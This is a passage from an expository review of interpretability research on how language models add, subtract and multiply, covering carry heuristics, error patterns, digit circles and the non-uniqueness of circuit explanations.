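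This procedure may or may not be the Clock. Ameisen and colleagues consider their graph broadly compatible with the work of Kantamneni and Tegmark. They see the last-digit and size features as high- and low-precision versions of the same method. However, a feature for numbers starting with 95 isn't a wave of any of the proposed periods.

The transcoder may also make the calculation look more like a table than it is. Its training favours features that are rarely active, so it could represent a smooth rotation as many separate entries. Ameisen and colleagues saw a similar effect with words. They looked at 12 prompts where Haiku's next word was "during" and found no single feature that promoted it in all of them. Larger transcoders also tended to have more specific features, so the number of rules in a graph depends partly on the size of the transcoder.

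### Unexplained error and hand-made groups

Haiku's largest transcoder had a 21.7 percent reconstruction error. The graph includes this error as nodes with no inputs, so part of the calculation has no explanation. A transcoder can also reproduce the right values by the wrong steps. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in a model and in its approximation, the effects were similar one layer later (cosine similarity of about 0.8) but grew less similar after that.

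Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, reports that a person needs a few hours to understand a circuit, even for prompts of only tens of words.

Much of that effort goes into grouping and labelling features, where researchers' expectations can influence the structure they find. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automated both tasks and included addition among its test cases. Its method groups components by the input tokens that drive them and the output tokens they promote, then uses language models to write and score the labels. The researchers still choose the number of groups by hand.

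### Why heads attend where they do

Attribution graphs treat attention patterns as fixed, so they show that information about 36 and 59 reaches the last token but not why heads attend to those numbers. If an attention weight itself depended on both numbers, the graph would leave out that part of the calculation.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a way to explain these weights. A head's attention score depends on the vector $x_q$ at the position that attends and the vector $x_k$ at the position it attends to. If features $f_i$ with activations $\alpha_i$ make up the first vector, and features $g_j$ with activations $\beta_j$ make up the second, the score is

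$$x_q^T W x_k = \sum_i \sum_j \alpha_i \beta_j\, f_i^T W g_j$$

leaving out constant and error terms. Each term shows how much one pair of features raises or lowers the score.

In the arithmetic example, Haiku checks a sum rather than calculating one. It answers yes when asked whether 18 + 5 = 23 and no when asked whether 18 + 6 = 23. At the position of the 23, features for numbers separated by intervals of 5 interact with the feature for the second operand. "Concordance heads" attend more strongly when these match, and "discordance heads" attend more strongly when they don't. The same heads also help Haiku check whether a banana is yellow.

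Kamath and colleagues found no clear sign that the model first calculates 18 + 5 and then compares the result with 23. Here the attention scores perform part of the computation, so an analysis that froze them would miss that part. Applying the method to "36+59=" would show whether the weight on one operand also depends on the other. In May 2026, Anthropic released HeadVis, another tool for studying attention heads, which displays their behaviour interactively.

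### Tracing neurons in an open model

Outside researchers can't inspect Haiku, but Arora and colleagues looked for similar structure in an open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They traced all 10,000 sums through the model's own neurons, which avoids the transcoder's errors, though they still froze the attention patterns.

For each neuron, they calculated how well its contribution to the output separated sums with a certain property from other sums. A score of 1 means that every sum with the property gets a higher contribution than every sum without it, 0 means the reverse, and 0.5 is chance. A neuron scoring near 0 separates the sums as well as one scoring near 1. For each of the ten possible last digits, at least one neuron scored 0.9 or more, or 0.1 or less. Neurons for the tens digit were noisier, and may instead respond to the approximate size of the sum, as in Haiku.

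They found almost no comparable neurons for other remainders. Remainders after division by 2 and by 5 had one clear neuron each, while scores for division by 3, 7 and 9 stayed between 0.4 and 0.6. These results fit both a table of decimal digits and circles with periods 2, 5 and 10. They fit less well with an ensemble that uses remainders after division by 3 or 7, which are among the heuristics Nikankin and colleagues tested for.

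Some last-digit neurons are also more selective than a simple wave would predict. Neuron 11237 in layer 28 contributes 3.67 percent of the traced output on average when the sum ends in 2, and 0.00 percent otherwise. If its contribution followed a wave with period 10, with negative values set to zero, the average for the other digits would be about a quarter of the peak. This comparison is rough because the contribution depends on the competing answers as well as on the neuron's activation.

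All the last-digit neurons that Arora and colleagues list are in layers 19 to 31, after the layer where Feucht and colleagues found neurons adding on circles in the base model. The later neurons may therefore be getting the last digit from an angle that already represents the sum. To test this, researchers could rotate the period-10 circle after layer 18 and check whether a different last-digit neuron becomes active.

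## Error patterns in sums of many digits

We can learn little about how Llama 3 8B adds from its errors on single-token sums, because almost any explanation predicts weak support for the correct answer in those cases. Longer numbers are a better test. There are about 81 billion billion ordered pairs of ten-digit numbers, so no model could store all their sums.

Longer sums also show how a model handles carries. Because carries move from right to left, a model that writes its answer from left to right, one digit at a time, needs to anticipate them. To begin the answer to 147 + 255 with a 4, it must account for the carry from 7 + 5, which raises the tens column from 9 to 10 and the hundreds column from 3 to 4. An imprecise algorithm should fail where a small inaccuracy changes a digit, while rules that check only part of the sum should fail where the rest of the sum changes it. Researchers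 can look for both patterns in a model's answers even if they can't inspect its internals.

### Mistakes in a single digit

In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) tested Llama 3 8B on 5,000 sums of seven numbers with totals below 1,000. Most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80 percent of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit, and it was often not the last one. For example, a wrong answer to 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 (correct answer 833) is more likely to be 633 or 823 than 831 or 834.

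These errors count against the idea that the model adds lengths along a number line, because that method would mostly miss by small amounts. The model's successes also count against a lookup table, because it added seven two-digit numbers correctly about half the time, and there are roughly 100 trillion such sums.

Levy and Geva trained probes that read each digit of a number as a point on its own circle. The probes recovered every digit for 91 percent of numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92 percent in Mistral 7B. In most other number bases, they recovered fewer than 20 percent of numbers. To test whether the model uses these circles, the researchers moved one digit's point to the opposite side of its circle in prompts such as "375 + 0 =", which should turn 375 into 325. The model gave the expected number only 10 to 15 percent of the time, and a number close to it about half the time. A random replacement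 would succeed 0.1 percent of the time, so the digit circles have some influence, but the model probably represents numbers in other ways too.

*Modular Arithmetic* tested whether models also calculate each digit separately. For example, the researchers ran 347 + 231 = 578 but replaced the activations of the units-digit neurons with those from 261 + 512 = 773, which should change the answer to 573. In Llama 3 8B, such swaps produced the intended answer in 51 percent of additions for the units digit, 33 percent for the tens and 68.5 percent for the hundreds. However, the main experiments excluded sums with carries, so each digit of the answer depended only on the digits in its own column, although the researchers concluded from a supplementary test that sums with carries use the same mechanisms.

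### Looking one digit ahead

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that models anticipate carries with a simple rule, which checks only the next column to the right. Let $t$ be the sum of the digits in that column and $c_{\max}$ the largest carry that could reach it, which is 1 when adding two numbers. The carry out of the column must then lie between

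$$\left\lfloor \frac{t}{10} \right\rfloor \quad\text{and}\quad \left\lfloor \frac{t + c_{\max}}{10} \right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. If the two values are equal, the rule gives the right carry. If they differ, it picks one at random. In 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13, and both 1.3 and 1.4 round down to 1, so the answer starts with 4. In 147 + 255, they add up to 9, and the rule has to guess between 0 and 1.

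Baeumel and colleagues tested this on Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, which write one digit at a time. Both models did well on sums without carries and on sums such as 252 + 163, where the tens digits produce a carry by themselves. They did poorly at predicting the first digit when the tens digits add up to 9, both in sums such as 246 + 155 = 401, where the ones column produces a carry, and in sums such as 256 + 142 = 398, where no column does. The poor results on sums like 256 + 142 are the best evidence for the rule, because a model that only had trouble with carrying would do well on them.

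Llama 3 8B showed the same weakness between its three-digit tokens. Its accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply in sums such as 111,382 + 111,634, where the hundreds digits add to 9 and a carry from the tens raises the total to 10. When Mistral and Gemma summed as many as 11 numbers, more columns became ambiguous, and their accuracy on the first digit fell roughly as the rule predicts.

The evidence that the models simply guess in ambiguous cases is weaker. Baeumel and colleagues calculate that the rule should get the first digit right in 97.4 percent of sums of two numbers, close to the 94.6 to 98.0 percent they measured. But they treat all 19 possible digit sums, from 0 to 18, as equally likely. Because 10 of the 100 pairs of digits add up to 9, a model that guesses in those cases should get about 95 percent of first digits right on random numbers. Gemma scored 97.1 percent without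 a worked example and 98.0 percent with one, so it seems to make some use of digits further to the right.

### A noisy estimate of the carry

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, explain similar mistakes differently. They gave Qwen3-4B, which also writes one digit at a time, 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. They stopped each answer at its first wrong digit so earlier mistakes could not cause later ones.

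Their central quantity is the carry potential, which measures how much the columns to the right contribute to the current one:

$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10} + \frac{r_2}{100} + \frac{r_3}{1000} + \dots$$

Here $r_1$ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, $r_2$ the sum in the column after that, and so on. For the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11, so the potential is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding down gives a carry of 1. The hundreds digits add up to 5, and adding the carry gives 6, the first digit of the answer, 651.

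Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates the potential with some random error and then rounds the estimate down. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, mistakes should cluster where the potential is close to a whole number. A $\sigma$ of about 0.05 fit best. At this level, the model should almost never get the carry wrong when the potential is 1.51, but it should carry 2 instead of 1 about 21 percent of the time when the potential is 1.96.

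The measured error rate did rise when the potential was near a whole number and fall in between, and the formula explained 80 percent of its variation. At the fifth digit, 93 percent of the errors were off by one. In one example, the model had to add 651,507,672,825, 369,229,089,834 and 294,552,136,401. The potential at the millions digit is 0.899, so nothing should carry into that digit, but the model wrote 9 instead of 8.

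The error curve had a similar shape in Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B. In Qwen3-4B, the estimated noise rose from 0.05 for three numbers to 0.12 for four and 0.25 for five.

Wen and colleagues looked for the potential inside the model using final-layer vectors from sums where the current column's total ends in 3. They shifted these vectors along the line between the average vector for a carry of 1 and the average for a carry of 2. In one sum with a potential of 1.96, the model had wrongly carried 2, and a small shift towards a carry of 1 corrected the digit. A sum with a potential of 2.36 needed a shift five times as large to change its digit. The vectors therefore seem to reflect how close a sum is to the threshold. But the same line also runs from answer digit 4 to answer digit 5, so we can learn little from the experiment about how earlier layers estimate the carry.

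They also built a consistency check from two probes on the final layer. One reads the last digit of the column's sum, and the other estimates the carry potential. If no carry within 0.1 of the estimated potential would produce the digit the model chose, the check replaces that digit. This raised the share of correct digits from 86.3 to 89.6 percent and of fully correct answers from 28.1 to 32.4 percent.

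A version without this tolerance got 86.7 percent of digits right. Giving it the true carry raised this to 96.0 percent, while giving it the true column sum raised it only to 90.5 percent. The carry is therefore the weaker part of what the probes recover. The repairs are less informative about the mechanism, because a probe trained only to read the correct digit did almost as well, at 89.1 percent.

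### Faulty algorithm or heuristic?

If the model works as Wen and colleagues propose, it follows the same steps for every sum. It adds up the column, estimates the potential, rounds down and adds the result. This looks like a single algorithm with one imprecise step, since every answer would be right without the noise.

In practice, though, such an estimate depends on very little of the sum. In a sum of three numbers, the third column to the right contributes at most 0.027 to the potential, about half the noise level. If the carry depends on that column or ones further right, the model can do little better than guess. A rule that checked two columns and guessed when they left the carry undecided would give similar answers, and most people would call such a rule a heuristic.

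The source of the noise matters more. The model always wrote its most probable digit, so the same sum should produce the same mistake every time, and the "noise" must depend on the numbers in the prompt. If potentials near 0.98 cause equally many errors whichever digits produce them, imprecision would be a good description. If the errors concentrate on particular combinations of digits, the estimate may come from many separate rules, some better than others. Wen and colleagues' error curve would hide this difference because it averages over all sums with similar potentials.

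Larger models make similar mistakes. *AI-rithmetic* had frontier models from 2025 add two numbers of up to 100 digits and looked at what it calls close carries, columns whose total is 9 or 10, including any carry they receive. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors involved carrying when such a total was 9 or failing to carry when it was 10. Several models seemed to get each close carry wrong with the same probability $p$, regardless of the others. The chance of getting all $n$ of them right is then

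$$(1-p)^n$$

With $p$ at 1 percent and 15 close carries, a typical count for 75-digit numbers, this is 86 percent. We would expect independent errors from random imprecision. We would also expect them if a set of rules failed on certain digit combinations, because those combinations are spread evenly through random numbers.

Most errors by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came instead from adding digits in different columns. The models probably make these mistakes when they locate the digits, before they add them. GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits in each number was a multiple of three, so that its three-digit tokens divided the numbers evenly.

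### Small models that carry exactly

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, trained 46 small transformers to add, subtract or do both with numbers of 5 to 15 digits. The training data included many extra examples of long chains of carries. An earlier one-layer model, described in *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023), could handle simple carries but not these chains. For example, it calculated 555 + 446 as 901 instead of 1,001. Of the 46 new models, 29 made fewer than ten mistakes in a million problems.

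From the accurate models, Quirke and colleagues derived an exact procedure that works from left to right. For addition, the carry $V_n$ out of column $n$ depends on the sum $s_n$ of its two digits:

$$V_n = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s_n \le 8 \\ V_{n-1} & \text{if } s_n = 9 \\ 1 & \text{if } s_n \ge 10 \end{cases}$$

A column whose digits add up to 9 is uncertain because it produces a carry only if it receives one from the column to its right. Nothing carries into the units column. In 555 + 448, the units add up to 13 and produce a carry. The tens and hundreds both add up to 9 and pass it on, so the answer, 1,003, starts with 1. The one-digit lookahead rule also separates certain from uncertain columns, but when a column is uncertain, it guesses the carry instead of continuing to the right as this procedure does.

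The researchers then searched each model for attention heads and MLPs that perform the steps in a workable order, and ablated them to check their effects. They found components for every required step in all 27 accurate models that could add. In four models, they also used patching to swap only the carry that decides a certain digit, and only that digit changed. In one five-digit model, keeping 48 of 152 components preserved 94 percent of its accuracy, while keeping 48 random ones preserved none. Under a harsher form of ablation, keeping the original 48 preserved 62 percent.

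This is much stronger evidence for an algorithm than a pattern of errors is, because the procedure predicts what each intermediate step should do. Quirke and colleagues make no claim about large language models, which learn arithmetic from ordinary text. *Carrying over algorithm in transformers* (2024) also located the steps of carrying in small models but found only suggestive evidence for them in fine-tuned models with 7 billion parameters.

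### Changing heads with the length of the numbers

A model with one addition algorithm should add eight-digit numbers the same way as four-digit ones. In the NeurIPS workshop paper *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024) tested this in Gemma 2 2B with every combination of lengths from one to eight digits. For each combination, they patched the attention heads one at a time and recorded which ones mattered. The results fell into three groups: numbers of equal length, sums where one number has a single digit, and all other sums. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model switches abruptly between algorithms.

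Their evidence supports only the weaker conclusion that the model uses different heads for longer numbers. The digits to be added are further apart in longer numbers, so the model may need different heads to fetch them even if it adds them in the same way. They also patched only attention heads, assuming that MLPs mainly retrieve facts, although other studies have found most of the calculation in MLPs. In Quirke and colleagues' study, different small models used different heads to carry out the same procedure, so a change of heads doesn't necessarily mean a change of algorithm.

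### Multiplication

A model's errors can also reflect how it was trained more than what it could learn. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) reports an example with products of two four-digit numbers. A two-layer transformer with ordinary training got less than 1 percent of them right, and a 12-layer one did no better. The same two-layer design reached 100 percent when its training examples initially included written intermediate steps, which the researchers gradually removed. Those examples covered only about one in a thousand of the possible problems, so the model cannot have memorised the answers.

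The models wrote the last digit of the answer first. With ordinary training, they got about 81 percent of the digits right. They learned the three rightmost digits and the leftmost, but never the four in between. These middle digits need the most information. The fourth digit from the right, for example, depends on four products of digits and on a carry from six more.

In the successful model, heads in the first layer combine pairs of digits, and heads in the second layer collect the combinations needed for each answer digit. Bai and colleagues also trained a two-layer model to predict the running total at each digit, which brought its accuracy to 99 percent without any written steps. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that the difficulty comes from writing numbers as a one-dimensional sequence, and that 321 parameters are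 enough when the digit products are laid out in a two-dimensional grid.

Wen and colleagues' formula does not carry over to multiplication. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested it on products of two-digit numbers in Qwen3.5-2B, where it predicted the error rate less well than a constant would ($R^2$ = −1.74). Across all the products tested in the paper, wrong tens digits had the correct parity 92.7 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent by chance.

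A model that could work out only the product's remainder after division by 20 would make such mistakes, because the remainder determines the last digit and whether the tens digit is odd or even. It could get this remainder from a circle with period 20 or from a table. Bolton and colleagues found a weaker version of the pattern in two other Qwen models and none in small Llama and Gemma models, so the explanation may not apply beyond one model family.

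### Different procedures, similar mistakes

Error patterns can rule out some procedures, but several usually remain possible. For example, exact carrying would not make 256 + 142 harder than other sums without carries, and adding lengths on a number line would not produce errors of exactly 100.

The lookahead rule and the noisy estimate both predict errors near whole-number potentials. With three numbers, the lookahead rule has to guess when the next column adds up to 8, 9, 18 or 19. The potential then lies between 0.8 and 1.2 or between 1.8 and 2.2. The general shape of Wen and colleagues' error curve therefore fits either explanation, and only the exact positions of the errors could separate them. The table shows how often each method should get the first digit wrong in four sums, assuming a noise level of 0.05:

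| Sum | Sum of tens digits | Carry potential | One-digit lookahead | Noisy estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 147 + 293 | 13 | 1.40 | 0% | 0% |
| 147 + 255 | 9 | 1.02 | 50% | 34% |
| 190 + 200 | 9 | 0.90 | 50% | 2% |
| 150 + 250 | 10 | 1.00 | 0% | 50% |

Sums like the last two would be the most informative. The counts in *AI-rithmetic* don't settle the matter, because they don't distinguish a column of 5 + 5 from a column of 4 + 5 that receives a carry. The lookahead rule gives the correct carry for the first but only a guess for the second. Even a clear result wouldn't show how the model computes the carry, since a bag of heuristics with one rule for each possible column sum could behave like the lookahead rule.

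Wen and colleagues also found errors clustered near whole numbers in an undertrained version of one of Quirke and colleagues' addition models. Models of this type can learn to carry exactly with more training. Such errors could therefore come from a partly learned algorithm, though the early version may instead have used a different method.

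## Formal arguments: when many rules amount to one algorithm, and what experiments can identify

If a large enough set of rules can behave exactly like an algorithm, the bag-of-heuristics and single-algorithm accounts of arithmetic in language models may be compatible. Simple mathematics shows when a set of rules can do this. It is harder to determine whether experiments can identify the procedure a network uses, because several explanations can pass the same tests.

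### Rules that compute exactly

For 226 - 68, the rules "between 150 and 180" and "ends in 8" together leave 158, 168 and 178. A third rule, which promotes results with a remainder of 8 after division by 25, leaves only 158, because 168 and 178 have remainders of 18 and 3. Removing the last-digit rule would then not change the answer, because 158 is the only number from 150 to 180 with a remainder of 8.

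These rules happen to solve one problem. For rules about remainders, the Chinese remainder theorem gives a condition under which they solve every problem in a range. Choose divisors $m_1, \ldots, m_k$ so that no two of them share a factor greater than 1, and let $N$ be their product. For any remainders $r_1, \ldots, r_k$, exactly one whole number $x$ from 0 to $N-1$ satisfies

$$x \equiv r_1 \ (\mathrm{mod}\ m_1), \quad \ldots, \quad x \equiv r_k \ (\mathrm{mod}\ m_k)$$

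where $x \equiv r \ (\mathrm{mod}\ m)$ means that $x$ leaves the remainder $r$ after division by $m$. The proof is short. Two numbers with the same remainders differ by a multiple of every divisor, and therefore by a multiple of $N$, so they can't both lie between 0 and $N-1$. There are $N$ numbers in the range and $N$ combinations of remainders, so each combination belongs to exactly one number.

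The divisors 7, 11 and 13 have the product 1,001, which is enough for all numbers of up to three digits:

| Divisor | Remainder of 226 | Remainder of 68 | Remainder of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 11 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 13 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The last column is the difference between the two before it. In the first row, 2 - 5 is -3, which wraps around to 4.

A toy model could have one rule for each divisor and each pair of remainders, or 49 + 121 + 169 = 339 rules. One of them is "if the first number leaves 2 and the second leaves 5 after division by 7, add a vote to every result that leaves 4". Three rules apply to 226 - 68. The correct answer, 158, gets a vote from each, and every other number from 0 to 1,000 gets at most two. Each rule is a crude heuristic, and the rules work in no particular order, but together they solve all 501,501 subtractions with operands from 0 to 1,000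 and no negative result.

McCracken and colleagues describe how neurons could build such a system from waves. A wave with period 7 that peaks at results with remainder 4 has height 1 there and at most 0.62 at other results. Subtracting 0.7 and setting negative values to zero leaves a neuron that fires only for remainder 4. Seven such neurons, with waves shifted by one step each, cover all seven remainders.

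The choice of 7, 11 and 13 is artificial. Arora and colleagues found almost no neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that track remainders after division by 7.

### Periods that overlap

The circles that Feucht and colleagues found in the same model have periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. These numbers share factors, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. Their least common multiple is 100, so positions on all six circles determine a number only up to multiples of 100. In exact arithmetic, the circle with period 100 would provide this information by itself.

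The shorter periods help when the calculation is imprecise, because they separate neighbouring numbers more sharply. To see how much, suppose each circle adds $\cos(2\pi d/T)$ to the score of an answer at distance $d$ from the correct one, where $T$ is the circle's period:

| Answer | Distance from 158 | Score from period 100 alone | Score from all six periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
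| 159 | 1 | 0.998 | 3.06 |
| 178 | 20 | 0.31 | 3.5 |
| 258 | 100 | 1 | 6 |

With all six circles, 159 scores far below 158, but 258 still ties with 158, and no other weighting of the circles would break the tie. A rough estimate of the result that is off by less than 50 would break it. In such a system, a rule like "between 150 and 180" supplies the part that the circles leave out, so it is part of the calculation rather than a sloppy substitute for it.

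Patched sums sometimes came out exactly 100 too high, perhaps because numbers 100 apart were tied. Feucht and colleagues report that the longer periods matter little for months, weekdays and hours. But if the patch carried only periods up to 20, answers 20 or 40 too high should also have appeared, and they describe only the error of 100. The patch therefore probably carries some information about size within the hundred.

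### What makes a set of rules a system

The toy model's rules work because they fit together. Four properties separate a system of this kind from a mere collection of useful rules.

The set of rules covers every case. If the toy model lacked the rule for remainders 2 and 5 after division by 7, seven answers to 226 - 68 (15, 158, 301, 444, 587, 730 and 873) would tie with two votes each. The same gap would affect about 2 percent of all problems. Counting neurons does not reliably reveal such gaps, because a model can treat one case as the default. For example, neither of the two neurons for odd and even sums in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B covers two odd numbers, but the model might default to an even sum unless a neuron indicates otherwise.

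The units are shifted copies of one template. For addition with modulus $n$, McCracken and colleagues describe a neuron by a frequency $f$ and two shifts, $s_A$ and $s_B$. With $w = 2\pi f/n$, its input is

$$\cos(w(a-s_A)) + \cos(w(b-s_B))$$

and it contributes to the score of each answer $c$ in proportion to

$$\cos(w(c-s_A-s_B))$$

The shift in the output is the sum of the two input shifts, so a researcher who has measured how the neuron responds to $a$ and $b$ can predict which answers it promotes. Independent rules could each be useful without sharing such a relation. Even neurons with different frequencies are alike, because renumbering the inputs in steps of a fixed size gives their waves the same frequency.

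A single algorithm need not be perfectly accurate, but its errors should follow from the procedure itself. For example, the Pizza algorithm handles nearly opposite numbers badly on each circle, but one formula predicts all of these failures. In a collection of separately learned rules, each rule has its own reliability. A model might be good at results that leave a remainder of 4 after division by 7 and bad at those that leave 5, simply because of which examples were in its training data.

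One sentence can describe all 339 rules of the toy model: for each divisor and each pair of remainders, a rule promotes the results whose remainder is the difference. If the rules were unrelated, the description would get longer with every rule. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, argue that a good explanation describes a system's competence compactly and helps to predict what the system will do in new circumstances.

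Compactness needs a careful definition because the single sentence "for each pair of numbers, promote their difference" also describes a complete lookup table. The table covers every case, its entries are shifted copies of each other, and it never fails. To exclude it, the description must list the parts as well as state the principle. For subtractions up to 1,000, the table needs 501,501 entries, while the remainder system needs 339 rules.

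### Is the result an algorithm?

The remainder system is arguably an algorithm because it applies definite steps to every input in its range. It takes remainders, combines them and counts votes. Many of these steps happen in parallel, but a procedure can still be an algorithm if some of its steps could run in any order.

McCracken and colleagues use "abstract algorithm" for a general strategy that leaves the details open. They compare it to breadth-first search, which explores a network by visiting all the neighbours of a starting point, then all of their neighbours, and so on. Programmers call it the same algorithm however they store the list of points, even though different choices lead to quite different machine code. Geiger and colleagues likewise treat "computational model" as a concept with clear examples and no sharp boundary, so a definition alone is unlikely to end the dispute.

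The case against is that a trained network may contain only an incomplete version of the system. A model might get every subtraction right except 226 - 68, for which it answers 168. We could say that it subtracts and made one mistake, or that it correctly follows the procedure "subtract, except that 226 - 68 is 168". Geiger and colleagues suggest that in such cases the simpler description may explain more, even though it is less accurate, partly because simpler descriptions tend to predict better. This is reasonable for one exception, but with hundreds the simple description leaves out much of what the model does, and a researcher could defend almost any algorithm by calling its mismatches with the model imprecision.

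Geiger and colleagues offer a practical way to judge such labels. We usually want an explanation to help us predict what a system will do with new inputs, how it will change with further training, and how far its ability extends. A researcher who has tested sums below 100 and concludes that Llama 3.1 8B adds with one algorithm should therefore be able to predict some of its behaviour on sums above 100. If the prediction fails, the algorithm covers a narrower range than the researcher claimed, or the model uses something else.

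### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Even if researchers agreed on what counts as an algorithm, experiments might not be able to find the right one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the usual tests in mechanistic interpretability lead to a single explanation. They chose networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation.

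The network in their first example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler operations. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether either "first but not second" or "second but not first" is true. A mechanistic explanation should identify which method the network uses and which neurons carry out each step.

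Méloux and colleagues used both common search methods. They first looked for circuits and then tried to interpret them. Of all the possible sub-networks, 85 computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each one, they listed every consistent way to read its neurons as logic gates, and found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

They then started from the algorithms. With the operations they allowed, there are 56 formulas for XOR. They tested only two, looking for groups of neurons that could hold the intermediate values. They found 159 placements of those values with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 percent, meaning that every swap of internal values had exactly the predicted effect. Both algorithms had such placements in the same network.

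As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. The circuit counts are underestimates because the search skipped the densest circuits.

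These results don't carry over directly to arithmetic. XOR has four possible inputs and two possible outputs, so a false explanation has few chances to fail. Sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 have 10,000 inputs and 199 possible answers, and an explanation can predict which wrong answer an intervention will produce, so experiments should eliminate many more candidates. Méloux and colleagues also found fewer explanations when they trained one network on several logic gates at once, up to about four. Language models learn many tasks with the same weights, which may have a similar effect.

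But the problem persisted in a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) extends the question to pretrained language models from three families. For each group of neurons that seemed to explain an answer, the researchers tested every subset. They often found alternative sufficient groups when the model's confidence in its answer was low, and fewer when it was high.

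Some of these explanations are compatible. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that an interpretation depends on the chosen level of detail, and that a circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself. "This neuron fires for sums with a certain last digit" and "this group of neurons adds angles" can both be true. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as conflicting only if they have the same aim and simplify the network in the same way, but name different algorithms or different locations. Part of the dispute about arithmetic may be between compatible explanations, with heuristics describing single neurons and the Clock describing what groups of them do.

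### When the mapping does the calculation

An interchange intervention depends on a mapping between the model's vectors and the algorithm's variables. Feucht and colleagues restricted this mapping to a few fixed directions, which makes it linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the test becomes meaningless without such a restriction. If a network solves a task, some mapping aligns it perfectly with any algorithm for that task that fits into its layers.

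The proof assumes that the inputs can be listed, that every layer preserves all the information about the input, and that at every layer, each possible output can be produced by some vector. Under these conditions, the problem 226 - 68 can still be recovered from the vector at a middle layer. A sufficiently complicated mapping can compute from this vector whether the subtraction needs borrowing, even if the network never does. After the swap, the mapping can supply a vector that makes the remaining layers produce the predicted answer. A lookup table that met these conditions would get a perfect score on both a test for column subtraction and a test for the Clock.

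Sutter and colleagues also tested this on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, by naming the recipient. With flexible mappings, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100 percent even for models with random weights, which cannot do the task. However, the flexible mappings failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in the mappings' training data. With linear mappings, accuracy in the largest model rose roughly in step with its task performance during training.

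Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They are willing to say that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that some mapping aligns with it, but they argue that this explains little unless the mapping also works on inputs not used to find it. By this standard, the patches between sums and months in Llama 3.1 8B are good evidence, because they worked with mappings trained on each task separately.

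### Different circuits with the same function

Researchers often take two different circuits as a sign of two different mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on a copying task. A Pythia model sees a random sequence such as A B C D, then some other words, then A B C again, and should continue with D. The five conditions differed only in how common the words were. An automated search removed connections between components one at a time and kept those whose removal changed the output by more than a set threshold. Running the search three times per condition on each of five models gave 75 circuits.

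In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, two circuits for equally common words shared on average only 38.5 percent of the connections that appeared in either. Circuits for words of different frequency shared 36.6 percent. Most of the variation therefore came from repeating the search with a new sample of words rather than from changing how common the words were.

The circuits were much more alike in function. Connections that the search found for only one frequency range improved accuracy on the other ranges 81 to 97 percent as much as on their own range. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. As a check, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or use memorised pairs, depending on a cue, and the same methods detected two mechanisms.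 They did not look for differences between token positions or between features inside a component, so they could have missed finer specialisation.

This makes some of the arithmetic evidence harder to interpret. The digit circuits and Italian number-word circuits found by de Varda and colleagues share only 13 percent of their neurons. That figure would be more informative with a baseline, such as the overlap between two digit circuits found with different samples of problems. A low overlap alone doesn't show that a model adds number words differently from digits.

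Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher when they kept all the outgoing connections of every component that contributed to a circuit, rather than only the selected connections. The arithmetic circuit of Nikankin and colleagues consists of whole attention heads and MLPs, so its high faithfulness shows that these components are enough for the calculation, but not which connections between them are necessary.

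Other choices of method can change the result. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven such choices and concluded that evidence from circuits is not robust to reasonable changes in the analysis.

### What a guarantee about replacement networks would add

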